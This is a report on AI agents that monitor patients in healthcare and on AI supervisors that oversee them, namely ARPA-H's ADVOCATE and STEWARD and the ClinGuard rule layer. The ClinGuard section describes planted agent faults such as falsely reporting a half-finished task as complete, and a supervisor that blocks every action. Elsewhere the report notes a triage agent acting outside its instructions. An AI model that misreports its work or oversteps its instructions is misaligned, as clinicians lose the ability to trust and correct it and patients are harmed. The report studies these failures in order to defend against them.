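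Severity tiers let staff deal with some alerts at once and leave others for later. Kim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which mortality was lowest when staff intervened within one day of a change in vital signs. This supports a 24-hour deadline for responding, although services that respond quickly may also be better in other ways.

Sorting alerts into tiers by urgency works only if few reach the top tier. Sentinel rated 63 of the 500 readings as emergencies, a rating that gives staff 60 minutes to contact the patient. At that rate, 1,000 readings a day would require 126 emergency contacts, or about five an hour around the clock, many of them for readings that most of the clinicians considered less urgent. The lower tiers also carry a risk. Sentinel missed 12 readings that needed action, and the published counts imply that ten of them would have waited up to 14 days for a review and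 two would have received none.

A cap on alerts per nurse protects the nurse's attention but doesn't reduce the number of patients who need help. Suppose ten nurses each accept at most 50 of the 1,581 alerts in the 2% example. If the alerts arrive in no useful order, the 500 they see will include about 56 of the 177 true ones. A cap therefore requires a good way to rank alerts and a plan for the other 1,081, such as sending them to a second team. It also makes understaffing easy to measure, because managers can count the unopened alerts. Without a cap, nurses might open every alert but read few of them properly.

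AI filtering can save staff time at a low cost. On the 467 readings that counted in the Sentinel test, the agent raised 106 fewer alerts than fixed limits did. At five minutes per alert, that would save almost nine hours of staff time for about $159 in model costs, or $18 per hour saved. If nurses use that time to reach sick patients sooner, more patients may get timely help overall despite the ten extra readings the agent missed, but the test did not measure this.

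Some filters learn which alerts a particular prescriber usually overrides and suppress them. Single-site studies have shown that such filters and severity tiers are feasible, according to the review that describes the UK nurses. But overrides can result from fatigue rather than good judgement. If tired physicians dismiss true warnings about potassium, a filter trained on those overrides may start hiding the warnings from them.

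Hospitals can also remove alerts that rarely matter. The academic centre with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and made the system more acceptable to staff. If the redesign kept every significant alert, the significant share rose from 8% to about a third. Better acceptance doesn't prove that the redesign kept them all, so a hospital should test stricter criteria on past cases in which patients came to harm.

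### When staff trust the AI too much

Fewer false alarms make the remaining alerts easier to believe, which is a problem when the agent is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who could consult error-free AI advice with physicians whose AI advice contained errors, all of them trained in using AI. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the second about 14 percentage points lower. Because both groups had AI, the difference measures the harm done by wrong advice, although the newsletter attributes it to AI exposure.

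Explaining an AI's advice may not stop clinicians from being misled by it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

The experiment most relevant to monitoring staff is reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). The participants were 59 registered nurses and nine physicians recruited through an online panel. Each judged 21 invented cases, 10 with correct AI recommendations and 11 with deliberately wrong ones. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones, even though they learned after each case whether the AI had been right.

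Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted many of them. A hospital that surveys its nurses about their trust in an agent will therefore not learn how often they follow bad advice. The experiment was limited because the researchers randomised participants between two sets of cases rather than between good and bad advice, and had no group working without AI. They also did not verify participants' licences, and most nurses do not usually make diagnoses.

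AI advice can still do more good than harm. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

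Physicians resisted bad advice far more often when they thought the sources didn't support it. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. When the physician thought that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When at least one source seemed to support it, they did so in only eight of 23 (35%). Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the sources, and the questions with persuasive sources may have been harder. The result still matters for agents that attach reasons to their alerts, because a plausible reason helps a nurse act quickly on a true alert but may also make a false one harder to reject. Asking staff to record their own judgement first is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough, since these physicians had already done so.

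Experience gives radiologists some protection against following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

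These experiments used far more errors than a good monitoring agent should make. Rarer errors would harm fewer patients, but each might be harder to catch because staff would have less reason to stay alert. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance in ten of them. It also found clinicians who dismissed alerts and others whose trust collapsed after they saw an error. Some nurses on a team could easily follow a faulty agent while others ignore a good one.

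Trusting a monitoring agent may be most dangerous when it doesn't flag a reading. In the Sentinel test, about one in 27 unflagged readings needed action. In the example where only 2% of readings need action, the figure is about one in 365. At that rate, a nurse who rechecked unflagged readings at random, spending five minutes on each, would work for about 30 hours to find one missed patient. Almost every check would confirm that the agent was right, so anyone would find it hard to stay attentive.

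### What nurses report

Override rates and experiments leave out much of what the work is like. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report published by the AI Now Institute in November, begins with a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI in 12 hours. A virtual nurse's alert interrupts her visit to one patient and sends her to another who might fall. Later she checks AI-written chart summaries and orders for mistakes, which takes time that a count of alerts would miss.

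The Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 reports in *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026) that the researchers held eight focus groups with a total of 16 registered nurses from six US states, and a workshop with about 60 nurses. Participants said that a scheduling program called Timpani had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. HCA, a hospital company that uses Timpani in more than 130 hospitals, replied that the opinions of 16 union members cannot measure the software's performance, and that the program has saved nurse managers a great deal of time. Both accounts could be true, since a program can save managers time and still produce bad rotas. A bad rota also reduces the number of alerts a unit can handle, however good the monitoring agent is.

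All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, which Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes as more opposed to AI than most US unions. The AI Now Institute also has a standpoint. Its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* calls the institute's research "action-oriented", and Wells and Park argue that the United States has enough nurses but hospitals save money by employing too few of them. They acknowledge that their sample is too small to show how common the problems are, so the interviews are mainly useful as evidence of what can go wrong.

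Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, says in Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* that there are so many false alarms that she struggles to tell which alarms are accurate. An opinion article in American Nurse describes Maria, a home nurse whose heart failure patient has AI monitoring. One morning the system rated him as high-risk because he had gained 3 pounds and his blood pressure was up. She hurried over and found "a person getting better". After three false alarms in a month, she began to delay her responses while she worked out whether each alert was real. This is one nurse's story, told by a colleague, but it suggests that nurses may lose trust in a system that sends few alerts if too many of them are wrong.

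## Can one AI system supervise the others?

An AI supervisor could probably catch many of the mistakes that monitoring agents make, and it would take far less staff time than having clinicians approve every action. But none of the supervisors described below has yet overseen agents in live care, and they will be much less useful if they make the same mistakes as the agents they check.

### Why people can't check everything

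Suppose a hospital's agents take 10,000 actions a day, such as sending a message, dismissing a reading or changing a dose. At five minutes per action, clinicians would need about 833 hours a day, or 104 eight-hour shifts, to check them all. The hospital could check a random sample instead, but that would usually miss rare errors.

If an agent makes errors at a rate *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A sample of *n* actions with no errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

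| Error rate to rule out | Reviews needed, all without errors | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

The reviews in the last row would take one nurse more than a year. At 10,000 actions a day, an error rate of 0.01% still means one error a day. If the sample contains a single error, the number of reviews needed rises from 30,000 to about 47,000. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, 30,000 clean reviews rule out an error rate of 0.02% but not 0.01%. The hospital also has to start counting again when a vendor replaces the language model.

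Sampling also does little to prevent harm. If 10 of each day's 10,000 actions are wrong, a team that checks 1% of them will find one error every ten days on average, probably after the error has reached the patient. A supervisory agent could check every action before it takes effect.

### ADVOCATE

ADVOCATE, the $62.7 million heart failure programme of the US research agency ARPA-H, will test this approach. ARPA-H chose the teams in September 2026. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc will each build an agent that deals with patients, and Stanford University will build the supervisor. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, will test the agents in hospitals and clinics, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate them independently.

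A clinician will prescribe the agent to a patient with heart failure or a past heart attack. According to ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the agent will then manage prescriptions by itself for heart failure, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm). It will also advise on food, guide exercise and arrange care, so one system would do most of what the 74-year-old's three agents do. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, wants the agent to handle tasks a cardiologist could do over the phone.

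The supervisor will receive both the patient's information and the agent's output. It will assess how urgent the case is, how uncertain the agent's reasoning is, and how risky it would be to act or to do nothing. It can then:

- let the action go ahead
- send it to a clinician for review
- stop the agent and switch it to a safe mode if its reasoning has deteriorated

The second and third options need staff who can take over. If the supervisor stops an agent at 3 a.m., there may be nobody to respond to its patients' readings until a clinician steps in, so stopping an agent too readily could also harm patients.

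ARPA-H requires the teams to develop an open-source protocol through which an outside supervisor can control the agent and change its settings while it runs. The safety lead in the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues had similar power and could change any part of the team's program. The protocol would also let a hospital supervise agents from several vendors in the same way, as long as all the vendors adopted it.

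ARPA-H wants the supervisor to work with agents for any condition, not only heart disease, and strongly prefers an open-source design so that others can use it. Warraich expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the patient-facing agents. Yet ARPA-H is funding three teams to build those agents and only one to build the supervisor, so the programme has no alternative if Stanford's design falls short.

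### What the performance targets would allow

The programme has two development phases of 12 months each, followed by 15 months of studies in health systems. ARPA-H may drop teams at the end of each development phase, based partly on the independent tests. The table shows some of the programme's targets.

| | First phase (to month 12) | Second phase (to month 24) |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient-facing agent** | | |
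| Appropriate actions | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Appropriate triage | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Serious errors | Under 5% | Under 3% |
| **Supervisor** | | |
| Judging the agent's accuracy | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Judging urgency and the risk of intervening | Over 90% | Over 97% |
| Judging whether tasks go to the right staff | Over 90% | Over 97% |
| **Both** | | |
| Response time | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |

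The patient-facing agent must also perform no more than a set margin worse than cardiologists in diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy. The first comparison will use synthetic data, and the second simulated patients.

A serious error rate of 3% would be far too high for an agent that nobody checked. If the 3% target applies to individual actions, an agent that just met it would make 300 serious errors in 10,000 actions. The target makes more sense as a minimum for entering supervised studies than as a standard for routine use.

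The supervisor's 95% target could also be misleading if it measures the share of all judgements that are correct. With 300 serious errors in 10,000 actions, a supervisor that approved everything would be right 97% of the time and would pass. To prevent this, the evaluators should set separate targets for sensitivity (the share of bad actions stopped) and specificity (the share of good actions let through). They could do this because ARPA-H has asked its evaluation partner to help refine the measures.

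Suppose the supervisor reaches 95% on both. It would stop 285 of the 300 serious errors and let 15 through. It would also stop 485 of the 9,700 acceptable actions. Clinicians would then review 770 actions, more than a third of them serious errors, in about 64 hours instead of 833.

If the agents made fewer errors, a smaller share of reviews would find one. With only 10 errors in 10,000 actions, the same supervisor would catch nine or ten of them but also stop about 500 acceptable actions. Only about one review in 54 would find an error, which could lead to alert fatigue. The supervisor therefore needs higher specificity as the agents improve.

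### The studies in health systems

In the final phase, health systems will randomise patients to the agent or to usual care. They will compare hospital stays, emergency and urgent care visits, cardiovascular deaths, serious adverse events and costs. The tests of Sentinel and other monitoring agents lacked this kind of evidence. Duke's part of the programme covers five health systems with large rural populations, according to Duke University School of Medicine.

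Kaiser Permanente plans to test agents on existing records, then bring the ones that suggest accurate treatments into its clinical work, with cardiologists overseeing them. After a pilot study, it will randomise about 2,500 patients at up to 21 medical centres in Northern California. An agent will help half the patients and their physicians with treatment decisions, and the other patients will receive routine care with standard decision tools.

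As described, this trial will test an agent that helps physicians decide, whereas ADVOCATE aims for an agent that changes some prescriptions alone. Good results therefore wouldn't show that the agent is safe without the physicians. The trial is also too small to rule out rare harms. If none of the roughly 1,250 patients in the agent's group suffered a particular injury, the true rate could still be about one in 400.

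Comparing the agent with usual care also doesn't show how much the supervisor contributes. If patients do well, the agent may have made few dangerous mistakes, or the supervisor may have stopped them. Records of the actions the supervisor stopped would help distinguish these explanations, especially if clinicians judged those actions together with a sample of approved ones, without knowing which were which.

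### Stanford's three stages

Stanford's supervisor is called STEWARD, and ARPA-H is paying $14.9 million for it, as reported by Vuong (2026), in *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare*. It checks a recommendation in three stages, each using more computing power than the one before:

1. The first stage looks for outliers. It compares the patient and the recommendation with data from clinical trials or, where there are none, with past decisions and guidelines.
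2. The second applies rules to the facts behind the recommendation, including the patient's history, the dose and possible drug interactions.
3. The third is an AI agent that examines the reasoning and the treatment decision in depth, and gives feedback meant to make the clinical agent more accurate.

STEWARD should also give staff a reason they can inspect for each of its judgements. Euan Ashley, one of the project's leaders, says that several treatments may be correct for the same patient, so the team concentrates on detecting the "smaller number of potential wrong answers". This is sensible, because a supervisor that approved only one drug for each patient would block many good decisions.

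The potassium example shows where each stage could succeed or fail. Suppose the 74-year-old has already switched to the salt substitute when an agent proposes raising her spironolactone to 50 mg. The first stage would probably accept the dose because it is standard for patients like her. The second could stop it if someone had written a rule about salt substitutes and her record mentioned hers. The third might find the salt advice in an old message.

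Staged checking saves resources because the early stages can settle most cases. But if a dangerous action looks ordinary enough to pass them, the third and most thorough stage may never examine it. Stanford could measure this risk by sending that stage a random sample of the actions that pass the early stages.

Speed is another constraint. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to respond within a second by the end of the second phase, but a thorough search of a patient's records can take much longer. Sentinel, for example, takes a minute and a half per reading. A dose change can usually wait a minute or two, so the third stage could hold it while checking. In a live phone call, the quick stages would have to do most of the checking.

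Akshay Chaudhari, who also leads the project, thinks STEWARD has the easier job, because "It's usually harder to be an artist than to be the critic". Warraich thinks the supervisor's job is harder. They may be thinking of different tasks. Checking one proposed dose is probably easier than planning a patient's whole treatment, but the supervisor has to make such checks for every patient, eventually for every disease, and notice errors that a capable agent missed.

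### Keeping clinical decisions in explicit rules

Atman and UpDoc also have safeguards in the patient-facing agent itself. In both, a language model talks with patients but explicit rules control treatment, so a persuasive but wrong answer from the model can't change a dose by itself.

In Atman's system, the language model interprets records and talks to patients by phone and chat, while a separate rules engine makes the clinical decisions. According to a company statement reported by Hodson, the engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 9,600 pairings of drugs with the conditions they treat, 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses and over 100 procedures for sorting symptoms by urgency. Before proposing a drug, the engine checks for reasons not to give it. It then records the logic, evidence and a hazard rating for each recommendation.

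Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, argues that a physician must be able to ask what the system checked, and that the system must give the same answer every time. Rules meet both conditions better than a language model can. Sentinel, for example, sometimes gave different labels to the same reading.

UpDoc's agent can propose an action, but a set of rules built by clinicians must validate it against approved protocols before the system carries it out. UpDoc already uses the same separation in a narrower product that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (Shrestha, 2026) describes how that product works, based on public regulatory records. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the method of adjustment. The patient reports meals, symptoms and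 blood sugar by voice or text, and fixed software calculates the dose within the clinician's limits.

The language model can still cause harm by passing wrong facts to the rules. Shrestha lists a misunderstood meal, a missed symptom of low blood sugar and a wrong unit among the possible errors. If a patient says that she skipped dinner and the model records a normal meal, the rules may calculate the wrong dose even though they are applied consistently. The system can reduce this risk by reading important facts back to the patient and refusing to calculate a dose when those facts are unclear.

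Rules also help only in the situations they cover. Insulin adjustment depends mainly on a few numbers, while heart failure treatment involves several drugs, kidney function, potassium, blood pressure and symptoms. Rahul Patel, Atman's chief executive, concedes that writing cardiology down as rules is slower than training a language model. Someone has to update the rules when the guidelines change. Having 9,000 criteria would not help the 74-year-old if none mentioned salt substitutes, or if the language model never asked her about salt.

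Even so, rules are probably the better basis for the first agents that change prescriptions on their own. A cardiologist can inspect a rule before any patient depends on it, and correcting a bad rule fixes the same error for every patient. A language model could still suggest exceptions for a clinician to consider.

### ClinGuard, a supervisor made of rules

ClinGuard applies similar rules from outside the agent. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, released in October, describe a supervisory layer for coordinating care, such as arranging a place in a nursing facility for a patient who is leaving hospital. It doesn't choose drugs or doses. A language model drafts each action but has no permission to carry it out. ClinGuard then checks:

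- whether the agent has permission to use the data and take the action
- whether each claim points to a source in the record
- whether the action follows the hospital's policies
- whether the plan is complete and consistent
- how risky the action is, and which person is responsible for it

ClinGuard can approve the action, return it for revision, or block it and call a person. It checks the action against a fixed copy of the patient's information and records which version of each rule it applied, so investigators can later reconstruct the decision.

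To test ClinGuard's checks, Wu and colleagues introduced five different faults into each of 300 proposed actions, 200 for synthetic patients and 100 based on real hospital records. The faults included an invented policy number, out-of-date patient information and a half-finished task reported as complete. A fault counted as caught only if the expected check responded to the altered action but not to the original. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of the faults in the synthetic cases and 87.4% of those in the cases based on real records.

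In most of the synthetic cases where ClinGuard missed a fault, a required item, such as a form, had been removed. ClinGuard caught 56.5% of these faults, compared with 99 to 100% of each of the other four types. The low figure is partly an artefact, because every original case already lacked a required document and had triggered the same type of check. Removing another item still changed the verdict from revision to an outright block in 95% of cases.

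The more serious limitation is that ClinGuard didn't approve a single action. The records lacked forms, insurance details and contact information that its rules required, so it always had a reason to refuse. A supervisor that refuses everything stops every dangerous action, but it is useless. The test is therefore little help in estimating how many acceptable actions ClinGuard would hold up in a real hospital. Wu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier system. It intercepted all 162 staged attacks on AI agents, but its developers hadn't tested it on harmless cases.

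The researchers also derived the five faults from ClinGuard's own rules, which favours the system. Faults taken from hospital incident reports would make a harder test, because nobody would have written the rules with them in mind. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to collect naturally occurring errors at Duke, where hospital units would start using ClinGuard in a random order. At first the system would only draft actions, and later people would approve every external one. Three of the five researchers are inventors on a pending patent for the system.

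In the test, ClinGuard's checks and record-keeping took roughly a tenth of a second per action. The whole process took about 25 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. A rule-based supervisor could therefore easily meet ARPA-H's one-second target, although checking a drug dose would need many more clinical rules.

Two other ClinGuard features would suit patient monitoring. It automatically reduces the agent's freedom when near-misses or delays increase, and it calls for a review if ClinGuard itself suddenly starts approving everything. The review matters because constant approval can mean either that the agent has become very good or that ClinGuard has stopped detecting its mistakes. ClinGuard also won't authorise any action when it can't check the rules or write to its log. That is safe for paperwork, but for urgent care the hospital would need staff ready to take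 over.

### When the supervisor makes the same mistake

Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 10,000 actions and a supervisor catches 90% of the errors, leaving one. If half of the errors come from a blind spot that the supervisor shares, it misses all five of those and catches 90% of the other five, so 5.5 errors remain on average. The supervisor then catches only 45% of the errors, half of what the hospital expected.

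In general, if the agent makes *E* errors, the supervisor shares a fraction *s* of them, and it catches a fraction *c* of the rest:

errors remaining = *E* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*))

The table shows how many of the 10 errors remain as the shared fraction grows.

| Share of errors in common | Supervisor catches 90% of the rest | Supervisor catches 99% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
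| 10% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.1 |

Improving the supervisor from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors if the two systems share no errors, but less than a tenth if they share half. In the second case, a hospital would gain more from a different kind of supervisor than from a better version of the same one.

ARPA-H requires the Stanford team to train the supervisor independently of the patient-facing agents, to keep it from becoming too ready to agree with them. But two separately trained systems can still start from the same underlying model. OpenAI is a partner in STEWARD, according to Vuong, and *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it also supports UpDoc's agent. This gives the evaluators reason to ask whether both will run on the same model, though it doesn't prove that they will, and UpDoc has used models from more than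 one company in the past.

Using different models would not remove every shared error, because both systems may rely on the same incomplete record or follow the same outdated guideline. The supervisor also needs some separate information, such as pharmacy records or the patient's answers to direct questions. Explicit rules help too, because they are unlikely to miss exactly the same problems as a language model.

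An agent's failure to act is especially easy to miss. When an agent proposes a dose, the supervisor can check it, but when the agent dismisses a symptom, there may be no proposal to check. ARPA-H's supervisor is supposed to consider the risk of inaction and look at what patients report. To do this well, it would have to judge many cases from the beginning, which takes more computing and makes it more like a second clinical agent.

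Testers can estimate how well a supervisor works by planting known errors. If the supervisor stops about 60 planted errors in a row, testers can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 5% of errors of that type. Waiting for 60 natural errors would take about 60,000 actions from an agent that makes one error per 1,000. But planted errors may be unlike the errors that the agent makes and the supervisor also misses, so testers should also have clinicians review real actions that both the agent and the supervisor accepted.

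### Should a physician approve every action?

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in a statement quoted by Fierce Healthcare that autonomous AI in heart care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety". He also said that AI can help physicians reach more patients, but that mistakes in diagnosing or treating heart disease can be fatal. The supervisor meant to catch such mistakes is still in development, and the lack of evidence about it supports his caution.

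ARPA-H wants to move beyond the current practice of having clinicians review and approve a model's output before it affects care, arguing that there are too few clinicians. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, and if a clinician must approve every step an agent takes, the number of clinicians limits how many patients the agent can reach. Patients are also harmed when nobody adjusts their treatment, so a fair comparison has to include the care they would otherwise miss.

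A physician's approval is also a weaker safeguard than it may seem. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations. If physicians accepted half of the 10 errors in 10,000 actions, five would remain, roughly as many as with a supervisor that shares half of the agent's blind spots. This comparison is rough because the experiment was artificial. A tired physician who approves hundreds of correct actions a day could easily miss more than half of the wrong ones.

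The two positions are closer than the quotations suggest. ARPA-H expects health systems to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations, and Ashley describes STEWARD as a tool to assist physicians. Whyte asks for clear oversight, which need not mean that a clinician approves every message. The disagreement is about which actions an agent may take before anyone reviews them.

A hospital could decide separately for each type of action whether AI supervision is enough. An agent could soon send appointment reminders without a physician's approval, while physicians continued to approve changes to spironolactone. The AI supervisor could judge the same changes without affecting them, and the hospital could count how often it disagreed with the physicians. If 3,000 consecutive changes contained no serious error, the true rate of serious errors would probably be below 0.1%, provided the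 physicians had checked each change properly.

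## What must a hospital or clinic put in place?

Before an AI agent monitors its first patient, a hospital should decide who is responsible for the agent, what it may do without human approval, and who will look after its patients if it stops working. These decisions are part of clinical governance, the arrangements that make a health organisation accountable for the safety and quality of its care. The steps below run from listing the agents to retiring them. They are based mostly on expert judgement and on failures seen in experiments, and there is little evidence on which steps protect patients best.

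### List the agents and name an owner for each

A hospital needs an inventory of its AI agents because it can't govern agents it doesn't know about, and some arrive without a purchasing decision, for example in an update to the record system. The inventory should list each agent's vendor, its language model and version, the data it can read, the systems it can write to and the patients it covers. It should also name one clinician who is responsible for each agent and can restrict it or switch it off.

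The American Medical Association (AMA) has an eight-step toolkit for health systems that begins with executive accountability and ends with monitoring and staff readiness. An executive can be accountable for the whole programme, but a nurse who doubts one agent's advice needs to phone somebody who knows that agent. For the 74-year-old with heart failure, a cardiologist might be responsible for the medication agent, a dietitian for the diet agent and a heart failure nurse for the recovery agent. One of them should also be responsible for the agents' combined effects, including those on her potassium.

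An agent's owner needs working hours set aside for the job. Without them, naming an owner probably adds no real oversight. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany. The participants expected agents to take over routine administration but also to create new work in checking outputs and handling exceptions. They described handing actions over to agents while keeping responsibility for those actions. The participants were volunteers talking largely about what they expected, so the interviews can't show how much extra work agents will cause.

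### Write down what each agent may do

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes an "automation scope of practice" for software, similar to the scope of practice that sets out what a nurse or a pharmacist may do. It records an agent's permissions and the conditions under which they apply. The paper's scale has five levels. The first four (A0 to A3) correspond roughly to informing, recommending, acting after approval and acting alone within limits. At the fifth, A4, the system manages care adaptively.

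Liu and Liu assign a level to each combination of task and action within a workflow. One important threshold is the point where an agent prepares an order that software could carry out. From that point on, a clinician must give explicit, informed approval for the particular case. A physician who clicks "approve all" on 40 draft prescriptions would hardly meet this standard. The second threshold is the point where the agent acts without such approval, and Liu and Liu regard crossing it as optional. Their examples show how to classify systems but do not test whether delegated action is safe.

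*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, recommends limiting agents according to how serious an action is and whether staff can reverse it. It recommends human review before high-consequence or irreversible actions, because a nominal check at the end may come too late. An action should count as reversible only if staff can undo its effect on the patient. A physician can cancel a prescription in the record in seconds, but that doesn't undo the effect of a tablet the patient has already swallowed.

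The table applies this to the 74-year-old, who takes the potassium-retaining drug spironolactone. The levels are illustrative, and her own clinicians might choose differently.

| Action | Permission | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Remind her to weigh herself or take her pills | Alone | Uses her current medicine list |
| Ask about symptoms and record her words | Alone | Marks any suggested cause as unconfirmed |
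| Alert a nurse | Alone | No other agent may cancel the alert |
| Dismiss a reading as harmless | Alone | Weight near a fixed target and no new symptoms |
| Suggest foods with less salt | Alone | From a list the dietitian has approved |
| Give an extra diuretic dose | With approval | Recent kidney and potassium results |
| Raise the spironolactone dose | With approval | Same results, and a follow-up blood test booked |
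| Recommend a potassium salt substitute | Never | Applies as long as she takes spironolactone |
| Change its own permissions | Never | None |

Dismissing a reading is in the table because it is a clinical decision too.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems* reports that the AMA toolkit also recommends rules on permitted and prohibited uses. Software should enforce these rules wherever possible, because written prohibitions are weak protection. Sentinel, the triage agent, sometimes escalated readings for a reason its instructions had ruled out. An agent without access to the prescribing system can't prescribe, however it interprets its instructions. The salt rule is harder to enforce because the agent could break it in an ordinary text message. A separate check could hold any message to her that mentions potassium or salt substitutes.

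### Run the agent before anyone relies on it

In a silent trial, the agent receives live readings and produces labels and draft orders, but the care team can't see this output and looks after patients as before. Reviewers later compare the agent's output with their own judgement.

The trial has to last long enough to include a fair number of true problems. A clinic with 100 patients who each send one reading a day, 2% of which need action, will see about 100 true problems in 50 days. If the agent catches 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%, which is precise enough to reject a poor agent. But reviewers can find the missed problems only by grading the readings that the agent dismissed. Grading all 5,000 readings at a minute each would take about 83 hours.

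During a silent trial, the agent may also detect an emergency that the staff have missed. Someone outside the care team should therefore see the most urgent labels as they appear and phone the staff if one looks right. These calls slightly contaminate the results, but withholding a warning to protect the data would be indefensible.

A silent trial can't show whether nurses will trust the agent too much, and it can't test an agent's conversations with patients. After the silent trial, the hospital could let staff see every output and approve every action for a small group of patients. It should run the medication, diet and recovery agents together at this stage, because the potassium danger appears only when their advice is combined. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, argue for measuring time to action, clinician oversight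 and results that matter to patients, as well as the model's accuracy. For the 74-year-old, the hospital could measure the time from a sudden weight gain to a change in her treatment.

### Decide who responds at night

Every level of urgency needs a deadline, a role responsible for meeting it and a backup to call if the person in that role doesn't respond. For example, if a nurse hasn't opened an emergency alert after 15 minutes, the software could phone the physician on call. The hospital should test this with a planted alert on a Sunday night before it enrols patients.

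Keeping one nurse on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time posts before holidays and sick leave. A small clinic can't afford that for a few dozen patients. It could share a monitoring centre with other clinics, as long as the centre's staff can see the patients' records and change their treatment. Or it could run a daytime service and tell patients plainly when nobody is reading their messages. If a patient then reports breathlessness at 3 a.m., the agent should direct them to emergency services instead of promising that a nurse will call. The clinic also has to limit the number of patients so that its staff can clear all the alerts.

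### Set stop conditions and plan for a stoppage

Stopping doesn't have to mean switching everything off. Liu and Liu's proposed controls include withholding a single action, lowering its permission level and suspending it. A hospital might set rules like these:

- If her potassium result is missing or out of date, the software withholds any proposal to raise spironolactone.
- If the vendor replaces the language model, the agent goes back to a silent trial.
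- If an agent's action seriously harms a patient, the owner suspends that type of action for all patients until the review is complete.

Numerical limits help owners act before anyone is harmed, but a limit that is too strict will stop good agents. Suppose the owner reviews 100 randomly chosen actions a week, and the agent normally gets 1% wrong. A rule to stop the agent at four errors in a week would halt it about once a year even if it was working normally. If the true error rate rose to 5%, the rule would stop the agent in the first week about three times out of four.

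A clinic's fallback for a triage agent needs staff as well as software. Judging by the Sentinel test, switching from the agent to fixed limits, the obvious substitute, would give the clinic about 74% more alerts to clear while its staff were also dealing with whatever had gone wrong. The clinic should keep a list of its highest-risk patients so that nurses know whom to phone first.

### Review incidents, keep logs and retire agents properly

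An incident review should cover near misses as well as injuries. If a pharmacist notices the salt substitute before the 74-year-old's potassium rises, the patient is unharmed, but the agents have failed in the same way as if she had been harmed.

In April, the AMA (2026) received a resolution calling for regular meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. The meetings would also cover delayed consequences of earlier care, which suits drugs whose side effects appear weeks later. But a monitoring agent is involved in the care of every patient it follows, so reviewing them all would overwhelm most clinics. Reviewing every serious event, every stop and a random sample of other cases would be more practical.

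Reviewers depend on the audit log, which records what each agent or person did, when, and on what information. For a dose change, the log should include the model version, the notes and results the agent opened, the permission it used, the person who approved the change, and any intervention by a supervisory agent. The log is reliable only if the hospital verifies each agent's identity.

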